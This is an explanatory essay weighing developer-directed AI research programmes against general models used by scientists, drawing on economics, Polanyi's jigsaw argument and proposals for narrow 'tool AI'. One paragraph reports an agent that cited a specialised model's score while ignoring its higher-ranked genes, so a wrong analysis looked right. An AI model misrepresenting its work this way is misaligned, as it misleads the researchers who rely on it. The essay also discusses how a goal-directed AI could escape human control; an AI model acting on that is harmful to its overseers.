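# Who should control frontier AI for science: general models for researchers or research programmes run by the developers

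## The two approaches and the decisions they involve

Companies that develop artificial intelligence can offer it to science in two ways. A company can choose a scientific problem, build a system for it and release the system, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Or it can release a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and let researchers decide what to use it for. A biologist might use one to plan an experiment, write the code to analyse her data or get through forty papers on one enzyme.

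Other arrangements cause most of the argument. A developer can keep its strongest general model to itself and choose which scientific problems to run it on. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, gives the example of an internal, unreleased OpenAI model, which in May 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Governments also run directed programmes. In late 2025, the US Department of Energy announced its Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents across its national laboratories.

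### Four separate decisions

Jeannot points out that "AI for science" covers two different things: an instrument designed for one well-defined class of problems, and a general-purpose assistant that works towards solving an open problem with little guidance. This distinction is useful for sorting systems, but it leaves open who controls them. In both of his examples of the assistant, a general model worked on open mathematics. One is the Erdős result. The other is a combinatorics problem that had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for several weeks before Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours. Knuth's problem was his own, anybody could pay to use the model, and he described the result himself. In the Erdős case, OpenAI controlled the choice of problem, the model and the description of the result.

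For any arrangement, it helps to ask who builds the tool, who may use it, who picks the research question, and who publishes the result.

| Case | Who builds the tool | Who may use it | Who picks the question | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, for one task | Anyone | DeepMind picks the task, each user picks the protein | DeepMind the method, users their own findings |
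| Claude on Knuth's problem | Anthropic, for general use | Anyone with an account | Knuth | Knuth |
| OpenAI's internal model on the Erdős conjecture | OpenAI, for general use | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 for a specific problem and left its use open, whereas the internal model is general in design but directed in use. AlphaFold doesn't quite fit its row, because DeepMind did not invent the question. Biologists had been trying to predict protein structure for more than 50 years and held a blind prediction contest every two years. Once the system was released, users chose which proteins to apply it to. The public *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* opened with over 360,000 predicted structures and covered more than 214 million protein sequences by the time of *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023).

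A small model from economics shows why the choice of question deserves its own column. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, split research into four stages and write scientific productivity, ω, as a product:

$$\omega = \alpha \times \beta \times \gamma \times \delta$$

Here α is productivity in generating questions, β in generating ideas, γ in designing what to test and δ in testing it. They place AlphaFold at the design stage. A developer that releases such a tool therefore raises γ and leaves scientists to generate the questions (α), while a developer that runs an internal model on problems it chooses also takes over generating the questions. Because the terms multiply, doubling γ while halving α gains nothing. Evidence from outside the formula is needed to tell whether developers choose worse questions than scientists would.

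### General-purpose models and purpose-specific systems

The general models behind chatbots learn mostly from very large amounts of text. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, put the training text of Meta's language model Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). ESM3, among the largest protein models, learned from about 771 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth as many, though text and protein tokens do not carry comparable amounts of information. AlphaFold 2 learned chiefly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment.

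The data determine what a system can take in and what it can return. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. It returns the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus an estimate of reliability for each amino acid in the chain. Users cannot ask it anything else, and even on this task its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences. A chatbot accepts any question a user can put into words and answers in words, but its answers are sometimes fluent and false, with no reliability score attached.

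Each design suits a different kind of problem. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) distinguish these problems by how many of the relevant variables a scientist can write down. Where the governing equations and symmetries are known, as with the forces between atoms, a designer can build them into a specialised system, which then needs less data. Much of experimental chemistry cannot be specified this way. Results can shift with the season because the laboratory air changes, and the datasets are often tiny. In one large collection of chemical text, the biggest dataset has 5.8 billion tokens and the smallest, on hydrogen storage materials, has 1,935. Nobody can train a specialised system on so little text, but a general model can make some use of it alongside other data.

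Specialised scientific models can cost far less to develop than leading general models. One training run of AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, and a prediction for a protein of 384 amino acids takes around a minute on a single graphics processor. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that training the weather model GenCast cost about $10,000 and that the final training run of Evo 2, a model of DNA, cost about $10 million. Leading general models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and even such figures can leave out most of the spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of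 models it released. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A university group could therefore train something like GenCast, though a frontier language model is far beyond its means. But the low price of a specialised system is partly misleading, because it can leave out the cost of the data. AlphaFold's training data were free to DeepMind because public funders had paid for them since 1971, and each protein structure had taken months or years of work. In a field without a comparable public archive, the data are the main expense.

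### Agents that call specialised systems

A general model can also operate a specialised one. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it carry out a task in several steps. If a researcher asks for a protein that binds to a virus, the language model plans the work, sends a request in a fixed format to a structure predictor, and uses the output to choose the next step. Since late 2024 a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, has let developers wrap a tool once for use by any compatible agent. In the Virtual Lab, one of the projects that Cai and colleagues review, agents used ESM and a version of AlphaFold, along with the modelling program Rosetta, to refine nanobodies (small antibody fragments). *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) reports that a general model driving Rosetta performed competitively with narrow design models and with human scientists.

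The language model and the DNA model contribute different knowledge. Cai and colleagues cite tests of BioReason, a system that feeds a DNA model's internal representations into a language model. When the question described the gene and its pathway in text and asked which disease a variant caused, the language model alone reached 90% accuracy and the DNA model added little. When the task was to judge from the DNA sequence whether a variant is harmful, the language model alone reached 49%, about chance, and adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised accuracy to 80%.

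An agent with access to a good tool does not necessarily rely on it. One agent, asked to interpret a DNA variant linked to cholesterol, named the gene *SORT1* and cited a score from the specialised model AlphaGenome. *SORT1* is the right gene, so a researcher who checked only the final answer would have found no error. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher, and the agent also got the direction of the effect wrong.

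### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the usual contrast between "open" and "closed" release with a gradient, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar one. For a working scientist, the gradient amounts to roughly six levels. In the table, a "filter" is a check that blocks some questions or answers, typically on dangerous subjects.

| Level | What an outside researcher can do | Checking a result | Repeating it |
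|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Read what the developer publishes | Only if the published output can stand on its own, as a proof can | No |
| Vetted partners | Use the model under an agreement, sometimes with extra permissions | Partners can also test claims about the model | Partners only, while the agreement lasts |
| Hosted service with filters | Ask her own questions outside the blocked subjects | She can check outputs, but cannot separate the model's behaviour from the filter's | Roughly, until the owner changes or retires the version |
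| Hosted service for all | Ask on any subject, with the same permissions as everyone else | She can check outputs, but cannot inspect the model | Roughly, until the owner changes or retires the version |
| Open weights | Run, alter and inspect the model on her own machines | She can also examine its internal workings and the probabilities behind an answer | Yes, with a saved copy and the same settings |
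| Open weights with code and data | Retrain the model and trace its behaviour to its training | She can also look for the answer in the training data | Yes, including the training, if she can pay for it |

In practice, nearly all hosted services have some filters, so the two hosted levels differ only in how much they filter. That difference matters a lot to a virologist but hardly at all to someone who works on prime numbers.

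Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it without anyone's permission. Specialised systems can also have any of these levels of openness. AlphaFold 2 was released near the open end, with open-source code and training data from public archives.

How much a closed model hampers research depends on what the researcher wants to establish. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, find a closed model sufficient for showing that a model can do something and for producing a candidate solution that others can verify. Others can check a proof, for example, without access to the model that produced it. Measuring how well a closed model performs is possible "only in principle", because the owner can change the model during the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a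 March and a June version in 2023, and the two versions' scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the measurements on them.

Hidden instructions and filters make things worse, because an outsider cannot tell whether they or the model caused a poor answer. Agents can also take different paths on two runs of the same request, as *PhenoIntel* (2026) notes of agents that plan, pick tools and interpret the results all at once. Open weights alone do not fix this. The variation may not matter much for a structure or a proof, but it does for a statistical analysis of a clinical dataset, where the steps taken are the method.

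Access for vetted partners is the least standardised level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three grades of access for outside safety testers, from "black-box", with minimal information about the model, to "white-box", with comprehensive information. The scheme is meant for evaluators, but a developer could offer a biology laboratory similar access. The laboratory could then learn more about the model than paying customers do.

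A company that hosts a model can open it further later, or correct a fault for all its users at once, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. It also does not always choose when weights become public. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each step towards open weights to demonstrated safety, so that more capable models can be shared under the right conditions.

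### Three measures

The time from a question to a usable finding is a better measure of the speed of discovery than the number of results a developer announces, because a result speeds up science only when other researchers can check it and build on it.

Breadth of access means the number and variety of researchers who can use a tool in practice. The ladder is an imperfect guide to this. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility. A laboratory can't use an open-weight model without the computers and skills to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach almost anyone. A cheap hosted chatbot may therefore serve a small university better than free weights.

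Dual-use risk, the third measure, is the chance that a tool built for beneficial research also helps someone do serious harm. The relevant quantity is uplift, the improvement over what the person could have done without the tool. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same idea to open-weight releases, using the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. It also points out that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before, while the small increases in risk add up to a large one.

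## Theory: who should choose the research questions

Long before AI, scientists argued about who should choose their research problems. In Britain, from the late 1930s, they debated whether society should plan research. J. D. Bernal, a physicist and Marxist, and Michael Polanyi, professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, set out the opposing positions.

### Planned science and the jigsaw puzzle

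In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay he turned into a book a year later, Bernal (1938) argued that the technical means to end hunger and most disease already existed, and he blamed their persistence on outdated political and economic systems. He thought a well-funded scientific drive could probably overcome other evils, and that denying money to useful research was only one step away from starving people. He therefore wanted society to direct science consciously towards human needs.

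Bernal did not picture scientists under command. He wrote that in science as scientists already practised it, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." The Spectator (1949), reviewing a later book, summed up his view as a belief that research can be free and efficient only with some central, but democratic, planning. *Red information scientist* draws on his papers in Cambridge to describe the blueprint in his 1939 book for reforming how scientists learn of each other's work. The war seemed to support his view of planning. In January 1943 he told a packed meeting in London that wartime organisation had taught scientists, for the first time, to work rapidly and effectively.

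Polanyi's classic reply, in *The Republic of Science* (1962), uses the analogy of a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose someone hires helpers to finish a very large puzzle quickly. If she divides the pieces among them and they work alone, almost nothing will fit, because the matching pieces are in other people's piles. If she gives each helper a complete copy, the group will do little better than its best member. She should instead seat everyone round one table, where each helper watches part of the puzzle and a particular lot of pieces. When one of them places a piece, the others look for what it has made possible. If one person directs every move, the group can work no faster than that person can.

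In Polanyi's analogy, scientists are helpers working on a jigsaw puzzle, and publication lets them see each other's progress. The argument depends on the claims that whoever knows a part of the puzzle is best placed to take the next step there, and that nobody can know the finished picture in advance. Polanyi illustrates the second claim with a BBC programme in January 1945, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, then 40 years old. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein chose his own problem, but the example also supports directed research, because the bomb came out of one of the largest directed programmes in history.

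Even if scientists choose their own questions, somebody has to distribute the money, and no scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi's solution relied on overlapping competence. A chemist can judge work in the fields next to hers, scientists in those fields can judge work in the fields next to theirs, and chains of such judgements connect astronomy to medicine. He accepted both public and private funding as long as its distribution followed this shared scientific opinion.

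Polanyi's evidence was an episode from his own career. In 1945, the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to help fill gaps between subjects. The Society's committees drew up lists of neglected fields, which Polanyi found vague and trivial. One recommendation, for a strong school of analytic chemistry, never reached him in Manchester. He treated the affair almost as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own sense of where a field is growing. But the universities mostly ignored the lists, so the episode is good evidence that advice without money changes little. It doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted on the advice. *Why Academic Freedom?* (2010), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, makes the related complaint that Polanyi's argument has little force against an official who wants to intervene only slightly.

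### Where the jigsaw argument weakens

An extra person can easily join in on a jigsaw puzzle, and trying a wrong piece wastes only a few seconds. But there may be only one particle accelerator of a given kind, so somebody has to decide which experiments it will run. Somebody also has to decide how to use the computing power behind a frontier model. These decisions can be made centrally without leaving the choice of questions to the equipment's owner. Observatories commonly let committees of astronomers divide up telescope time, which is close to Polanyi's own rule for distributing money. An AI model could have a similar arrangement. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said he would have preferred a slower effort along the lines of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

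Polanyi's argument works less well for problems that need one large team. In a jigsaw, people can see at once that a piece fits, and each correct piece helps the next person, but half a space telescope is useless. When the components are valuable only together, as with parts of the effort to sequence the human genome, no individual has much reason to start, and somebody has to organise the whole. Polanyi partly conceded this. He allowed that scientists might willingly serve public tasks in an emergency, and he left out the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories, which are the relevant comparison for AI companies.

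Polanyi also assumed that each scientist, left alone, makes the best contribution she can. Channing and Ghosh (2025) doubt this in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*. They argue that publication pressure, grant cycles and the boundaries between disciplines scatter effort over hundreds of narrow applications, while problems that hold back many fields get too little attention. One such problem is finding faster ways to solve the equations behind both weather forecasting and aircraft design. They add that careers reward new models more than datasets, although a good dataset stays useful for much longer. This is an argument, and they don't measure the loss. Their best example is CASP, the protein structure prediction contest that preceded AlphaFold. Its organisers set the problem and the scoring, which Bernal could have called planning, but anyone could enter and choose their own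 methods, so Polanyi might not have objected.

The jigsaw argument allows a company to choose its own problems. A developer that runs an internal model on a conjecture is one more helper with the puzzle, provided the other helpers can see its work. The argument applies fully if the developer keeps its results secret. Polanyi thought that scientists isolated from each other's results would soon run out of problems worth solving. The argument also applies fully if one tool is so much better than the alternatives that scientists without it cannot compete. The tool's owner would then be choosing problems for the whole field, even if it didn't mean to.

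*Science as Collective Sensemaking*, in the newsletter Republic of Science, applies Polanyi to AI and suggests that a finding becomes science only when other scientists have understood it and built on it. If so, the speed at which scientists absorb results could limit the gains from AI under either arrangement. No measurements support this conjecture.

### A price for freedom

Polanyi's argument leaves out wages and costs, so it gives no way to tell when the drawbacks of freedom outweigh its benefits. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein later supplied one in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008). They deliberately leave out the usual case for public science, that companies underinvest in knowledge they cannot keep to themselves. In their model, universities still have a role even though a company can fully own an idea from the first day.

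A line of research starts with an idea and passes through several stages. It leads to a product worth V if every stage succeeds, and is worth nothing otherwise. At each stage a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an "alternative" one, which may interest her more but does not advance the line.

Nobody knows in advance which strategy she will prefer, because that depends on what the work turns out to involve. With probability q she prefers the practical one. If she is free to choose, she will work for a wage R, which is what she could earn elsewhere. If her employer can force the practical strategy on her, she bears a cost z whenever she would have preferred the other. She therefore asks for a higher wage to cover the risk:

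$$w_{\text{directed}} = R + (1-q)\,z$$

A university pays R and gets a success probability of qp. A company pays more and gets p. Let Π be the value of completing the present stage, which for the last stage is V. Direction is the better choice when

$$p\Pi - R - (1-q)z \;>\; q\,p\Pi - R$$

and this simplifies to

$$p\Pi > z$$

So the work should go to the company, which can direct it, when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the extra pay a scientist would need to do work she would rather not do. The probability q drops out because the company gains from its authority in the same cases where it has to compensate her.

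An example with invented numbers shows how the answer changes along a line of research. The line has four stages, each with a one-half probability of success, and leads to a product worth $4 million. A free scientist costs $100,000 per stage and prefers the practical strategy nine times in ten. If z is $250,000, a directed scientist costs $125,000 per stage. The calculation has to start at the last stage, because the value of each stage depends on the stages after it.

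| Stage | Value of success (Π) | pΠ, to compare with z = $250,000 | Net value if directed | Net value if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | **$1,875,000** | $1,700,000 |
| 3 | $1,875,000 | $937,500 | **$812,500** | $743,750 |
| 2 | $812,500 | $406,250 | **$281,250** | $265,625 |
| 1 (first) | $281,250 | $140,625 | $15,625 | **$26,563** |

The prize at the last stage is $2 million, and if a tenth of the scientists worked on something else, the expected loss would far exceed the extra wages needed to direct them. At the first stage the expected prize is only about $140,000, so direction is not worth the extra wages. Aghion and colleagues prove that, on a single line of research, free stages always come before directed ones, even if some stages are riskier than others. But a large enough prize can make direction worthwhile from the start. The paper's opening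 example, a $10 billion drug ten stages away, meets the condition for direction at stage one unless scientists prefer the practical strategy almost every time.

When the number of scientists can vary, a company that takes over too early can also lower the chance of success. In an eight-stage example from Aghion and colleagues, the best policy keeps the first three stages in a university, and the line of research succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a company buys the idea after one stage, it succeeds only 4.4% of the time. The company hires only about two scientists for the second stage and has a 20% chance of completing it, compared with 50% at a university. The example favours the university because it assumes that academic labour costs nothing.

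That assumption hides a weakness. In the one-scientist version of the model, a free stage can cover its own wages at a point where a company would lose money only if qz exceeds R. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that they gave up roughly 20–30% of salary for more freedom. With a premium of 25%, the condition holds only if scientists would choose the practical strategy more than 80% of the time without being told to. The table therefore uses nine times in ten. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's method misses scientists who would not work for a company at any wage. A government may also fund early research for other reasons.

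Their second version of the model makes a stronger case for freedom. Here the alternative strategy is sometimes more than a distraction, because with probability r it opens g new lines of research, each worth Π<sub>new</sub>. The condition for direction becomes

$$p\Pi > z + r\,g\,\Pi_{\text{new}}$$

A company ignores the last term, because the new lines of research start too far from any product to be profitable at company wages. An idea held by a company should therefore lead to fewer and narrower lines of research. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, of which only one changed its main line of business between its first business plan and its third year on the stock market. They admit that this is a weak test, since investors may pick firms that already know what they want to do. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion,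 Dewatripont and colleagues, provides a sharper test by applying the model to research with engineered mice.

### Labour that needs no wage premium

A language model needs no extra pay to work on someone else's problem. Aghion and colleagues did not consider such labour in their 2008 paper, so applying their model to it is an inference, not one of their results. If z is zero, the first condition becomes pΠ > 0, and directing the work is better at every stage that has any value. If directed labour in the four-stage example costs the same $100,000 as free labour, the first stage is worth $62,500 with directed labour and $46,250 with free labour.

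The premium disappears for anyone who can use the AI model, not only for its developer, so this is no reason for AI companies to run research from the first stage onwards. A professor with a subscription directs the same labour on the same terms as the developer's staff, so wages no longer separate the two. The remaining difference is knowledge of which strategy is the practical one, and the basic theoretical model assumes that the company has this knowledge at no cost.

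A later part of the paper drops this assumption. A supervisor can learn which strategy is practical with probability λ, at a cost of θλ²/2, where θ measures how hard the project is to understand. The best choice is

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-q)\,p\Pi}{\theta}$$

which has no z in it, so this cost remains when wages stop mattering. At the first stage of the example with cheap labour, pΠ is $162,500 and knowing the right strategy is worth a tenth of that, $16,250. If θ is $100,000 and the later stages stay as they were, the supervisor will make the effort to understand only about 16% of the time. The gain from direction falls from $16,250 to about $1,300. Direction still comes out slightly ahead, but by very little.

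The possibility of new lines can reverse even that result. If the alternative strategy had a one-in-ten chance of opening four lines worth $500,000 each, its expected value would be $200,000, more than the practical strategy's $162,500. Cheap labour would let the company follow up such lines itself, which is too expensive in the original model, but somebody in the company would first have to notice them.

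The paper also explains why a commitment to research freedom is valuable. In its model, a company always keeps the authority to interfere later, while a university commits itself not to. Companies such as 3M and Google have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research, but under the model's assumption they could still interfere. Access to AI raises a similar problem, because the owner of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, while a developer that releases open weights gives up that power. The difference matters to a laboratory deciding whether to spend two years building its methods around a model.

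### Why suppliers and users both invest too little

Such laboratories matter to economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, which change many industries. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, described three features of these technologies: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they have "innovational complementarities". This means that improving the general technology makes users' own inventions more valuable, and those inventions make it more worthwhile to improve the technology further. For example, a factory gained little from replacing its steam engine with an electric motor until somebody redesigned the factory.

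When a developer and laboratories decide whether to invest, each side ignores the other's gain. Suppose an improvement to a general model would cost its developer $10 million, bring in $7 million of extra revenue, and be worth another $8 million to laboratories beyond what they pay. The developer turns the project down, even though the total gain of $15 million exceeds the cost. Suppose also that a laboratory is considering whether to spend $100,000 on organising its data and training its staff to use the model. The laboratory would gain $80,000 and the developer $40,000, so the laboratory turns its project down too. Each refusal makes the next one more likely, because a weaker model gives laboratories less reason to prepare for it, and fewer prepared laboratories mean less revenue for the developer.

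Users also affect each other. When a chemistry group's purchases make a better model worth building, biologists benefit too, although neither group had reason to consider the other.

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to research and call AI a "general purpose meta-technology", because it is a tool for finding new technologies. In their account, the gain from AI depends on scientists' expertise in using it, which they can build up only with tools they have. A developer that keeps its model internal therefore loses subscriptions, and it also prevents outside scientists from building that expertise and making inventions from which the developer would have learned what to improve next.

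A directed programme fixes the underinvestment one problem at a time, because a company that builds the system, prepares the data and keeps the benefit has reason to count all the gains. But the programme misses every use that nobody in the company thought of. That loss grows with the number of possible uses, from small for a tool with one use to very large for a tool with thousands.

### Who improves scientific instruments

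Some direct evidence on how users' innovations differ from suppliers' comes from *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (Riggs and von Hippel, 1994). The study examined who developed 64 improvements to two types of instrument, Auger and ESCA, which scientists use to analyse the chemistry of solid surfaces. Users tended to develop the improvements of high scientific importance, and manufacturers those of high commercial importance. *Users' Low-Cost Innovation Niches* (von Hippel, 2005) gives the figures by type of improvement.

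| What the improvement did | Number | By users | By manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the instrument do something new | 17 | 82% | 18% |
| Made it more sensitive, sharper or more accurate | 23 | 48% | 52% |
| Made it more convenient or reliable | 24 | 13% | 87% |

Users were the first to adapt the instruments to image magnetic regions too small for a microscope to show, while manufacturers were the first to put the adjustments under computer control. Users made only about 28 of the 64 improvements in the sample, so the study doesn't show that they innovate more than manufacturers. Users find new uses for the instruments, and manufacturers make the instruments work better for existing uses. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the top row contains only 17 improvements and the study covers only two related instruments.

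Von Hippel's explanation is that information can be "sticky", meaning hard to transfer from the person who has it to the person who needs it. He describes a robot arm that an outside group built to place chips on circuit boards in a computer factory. It worked in the developers' laboratory but failed in the factory whenever a board was light yellow, because its camera could not pick out the metal markings. The factory staff knew that the boards varied in colour, but the samples they had sent happened to be green, and neither side realised that colour mattered. No reasonable list of questions would have caught this, since boards have dozens of properties and colour became relevant only once the engineers had chosen that camera.

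A simpler possible explanation is that manufacturers leave new functions alone because those functions earn less. Von Hippel concedes that the instrument study cannot rule this out, but he cites a later study that took expected profit into account. It covered 24 inventory-management innovations that the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan developed with the electronics company NEC. Where knowledge of the shops was hard to transfer, Seven-Eleven did more of the design that depended on it.

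A general model may make some information less sticky. Information can be sticky because the recipient lacks the background to understand a field, and a model trained on much of the scientific literature has a good deal of that background. But the colour of the boards was not in any literature, and neither is much of what decides whether an experiment works, such as which batch of cells grows badly.

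### When direction should win and when free choice should

Direction should do best when researchers have already stated the problem and agreed what would count as a solution, when few steps remain or a solution would be enormously valuable, and when one team has to do the work as a whole. Protein structure prediction fitted this description closely. Choosing which proteins to study was the opposite kind of problem, because there were millions of candidates and the reasons to care about particular ones were spread across thousands of laboratories. DeepMind left that choice to users, as these theories imply it should.

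Famous open problems in mathematics also suit research programmes run by developers. The problems are public, other people can check a proof, and solving them takes no local knowledge. Companies that run internal models on them should therefore do well, but their success will be weak evidence about fields where the main difficulty is finding the right question. In experimental biology, developer-run programmes are likely to make more mistakes because they miss details that only the people at the bench know. They are also likely to favour results with commercial value.

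Letting researchers choose their own questions should work better early in a line of research, and wherever a tool has many uses or a detour may be worth more than the original goal. This approach needs results that everyone can see, and researchers will probably neglect shared datasets and bottlenecks. A funder can fix some of that by paying for the dataset or running a contest, without taking over anyone's research. None of these theories accounts for the harm from misuse, so their case for wide access is weaker for a tool that could help someone make a pathogen.

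The theories conflict on who should direct early research when AI labour is cheap. Without the wage premium, the wage model slightly favours direction, while Polanyi and von Hippel favour leaving the choice to the people closest to the problem. The disagreement depends on whether a developer, or the model itself, can learn enough about a field to choose its questions well. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2025 that human judgement would keep an advantage in choosing questions for about ten years. If that assumption fails sooner, scientists lose the best theoretical argument for leaving the choice to them, though they would still have Polanyi's argument against letting one organisation make all the decisions.

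## The argument for building narrow scientific systems first

AlphaFold does one task, has no goals and cannot act on the world, yet its developers won a Nobel Prize for it. If systems like it can supply most of what scientists want from AI, developers could build those first and leave general, autonomous AI until somebody knows how to control it. Little would be lost by waiting, since general AI could still be built later, whereas an accident with a system more capable than its makers might do permanent damage.

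The argument holds only if narrow systems are enough for most of science, they are safer than general ones, and somebody pays for them. Developers must also hold off on building general AI in the meantime, although each could gain by building it before its rivals. The argument's best-known proponents disagree about what should happen to general models.

### Who makes the argument, and why

Demis Hassabis told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that, given his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold. He gave more detail in an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, transcribed by the site Versolexis. Ideally, the best scientists would have worked together, as physicists do at CERN, on the last stages of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. They would have understood each step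 before taking the next, even if this took ten or twenty years longer. Meanwhile, developers would have used the same algorithms to build "many types of AlphaFolds", which would have given the public new medicines, materials and perhaps energy sources. Hassabis still wanted AGI, but the general models would have stayed in the lab, where outside scientists could not have put their own questions to them.

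Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and the MIT professor Max Tegmark, its president, want developers not to build AGI until they can guarantee its safety. Tegmark was arguing for "tool AI" in November 2024, as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported. In a later talk, which Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarises, he argued that AI with one or two of three powers (intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy) remains a tool, as AlphaFold and self-driving cars do, while AI with all three could replace people. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) makes the same distinction. In its chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that tools can give humanity almost everything it wants, but concedes that curing all diseases would take longer.

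Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. Aguirre allows general systems up to human level, and also clever "oracles" that only answer questions. A biologist could keep using a chatbot under his rules, but he would forbid a superhuman agent that runs her whole project. He would also restrict open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in May 2026, he emphasised purpose-built tools more than he had before.

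Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the nonprofit LawZero, has a different plan, called "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. By this argument, narrow systems are safer because they know little outside their subject. Scientist AI would know about every subject, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to return a probability.

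| System | What it knows about | Goals | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | One task | None | Return a structure |
| Narrow agent, such as one running a drug-discovery robot | One domain | Yes | Act within that domain |
| Scientist AI | Any subject | None, by design | Return a probability |
| General agent | Any subject | Yes | Write code, use the internet, give orders |

Scientist AI would have two parts. One, the world model, proposes theories T that could explain the data D, and weighs each by how well it fits and how short it is:

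$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T) \times 2^{-\text{length}(T)}$$

Length is in bits, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The other part takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and averages over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.75 and gives a drug a 10% chance of harming patients, while another has a weight of 0.25 and puts the chance at 90%. The weighted average is a 30% chance of harm, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would estimate 10%. Nobody can list every theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the average.

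The same machinery can choose experiments. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results with certainty yields one full bit of information and shows which is right, while one for which they predict the same result teaches nothing. The system would propose experiments that distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. Bengio and colleagues expect narrow networks to be enough for many investigations, at least for now, because most investigations stay within one domain. Where narrow networks are not enough, they suggest distilling narrow systems from a general Scientist AI, which would mean building the general system first.

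### Whether narrow systems are enough

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis gives three conditions that make a problem suitable for DeepMind's methods. The problem must involve searching an enormous number of combinations, there must be enough data, or a simulator, to learn what plausible solutions look like, and there must be a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all three, because an average protein has about 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes, laboratories had determined some 150,000 structures, and a folded protein settles into a state of low energy.

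A lot of scientific work fails at least one of the conditions. There is no score to maximise for reading forty papers on an enzyme, or for working out why a control sample went wrong. Analysis code is easier to check, but every laboratory needs different code. A narrow system for reading papers would need a command of language and broad background knowledge, which would make it a general model.

Aguirre argues that physicists and biologists already exist, so AI only has to give them better tools. This works best where a tool removes the slowest step. In drug discovery, a tool can leave much of the work still to do. AlphaFold gives the shape of a protein, but a chemist still has to find the right place on its surface to bind, design a compound that sticks there, and check that it doesn't affect the body's other 20,000 or so proteins. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun out, is building a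 system for each of these steps and has 18 or 19 drug programmes. The compound then has to go through clinical trials. Hassabis says a drug takes about ten years on average and that only about 10% get through all the clinical stages. If design took three of those years and software eliminated that time, the drug would still take seven, unless the better designs also failed less often.

General models can't simply replace the narrow ones either. In the BioReason tests, a language model working from the DNA sequence alone did no better than chance at spotting harmful variants. The narrow-first argument is strong for tasks like this. But its claim that narrow systems can deliver most of the benefit depends on how much of a scientist's work consists of such tasks, and none of its supporters measures this.

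### Whether narrow systems are safer

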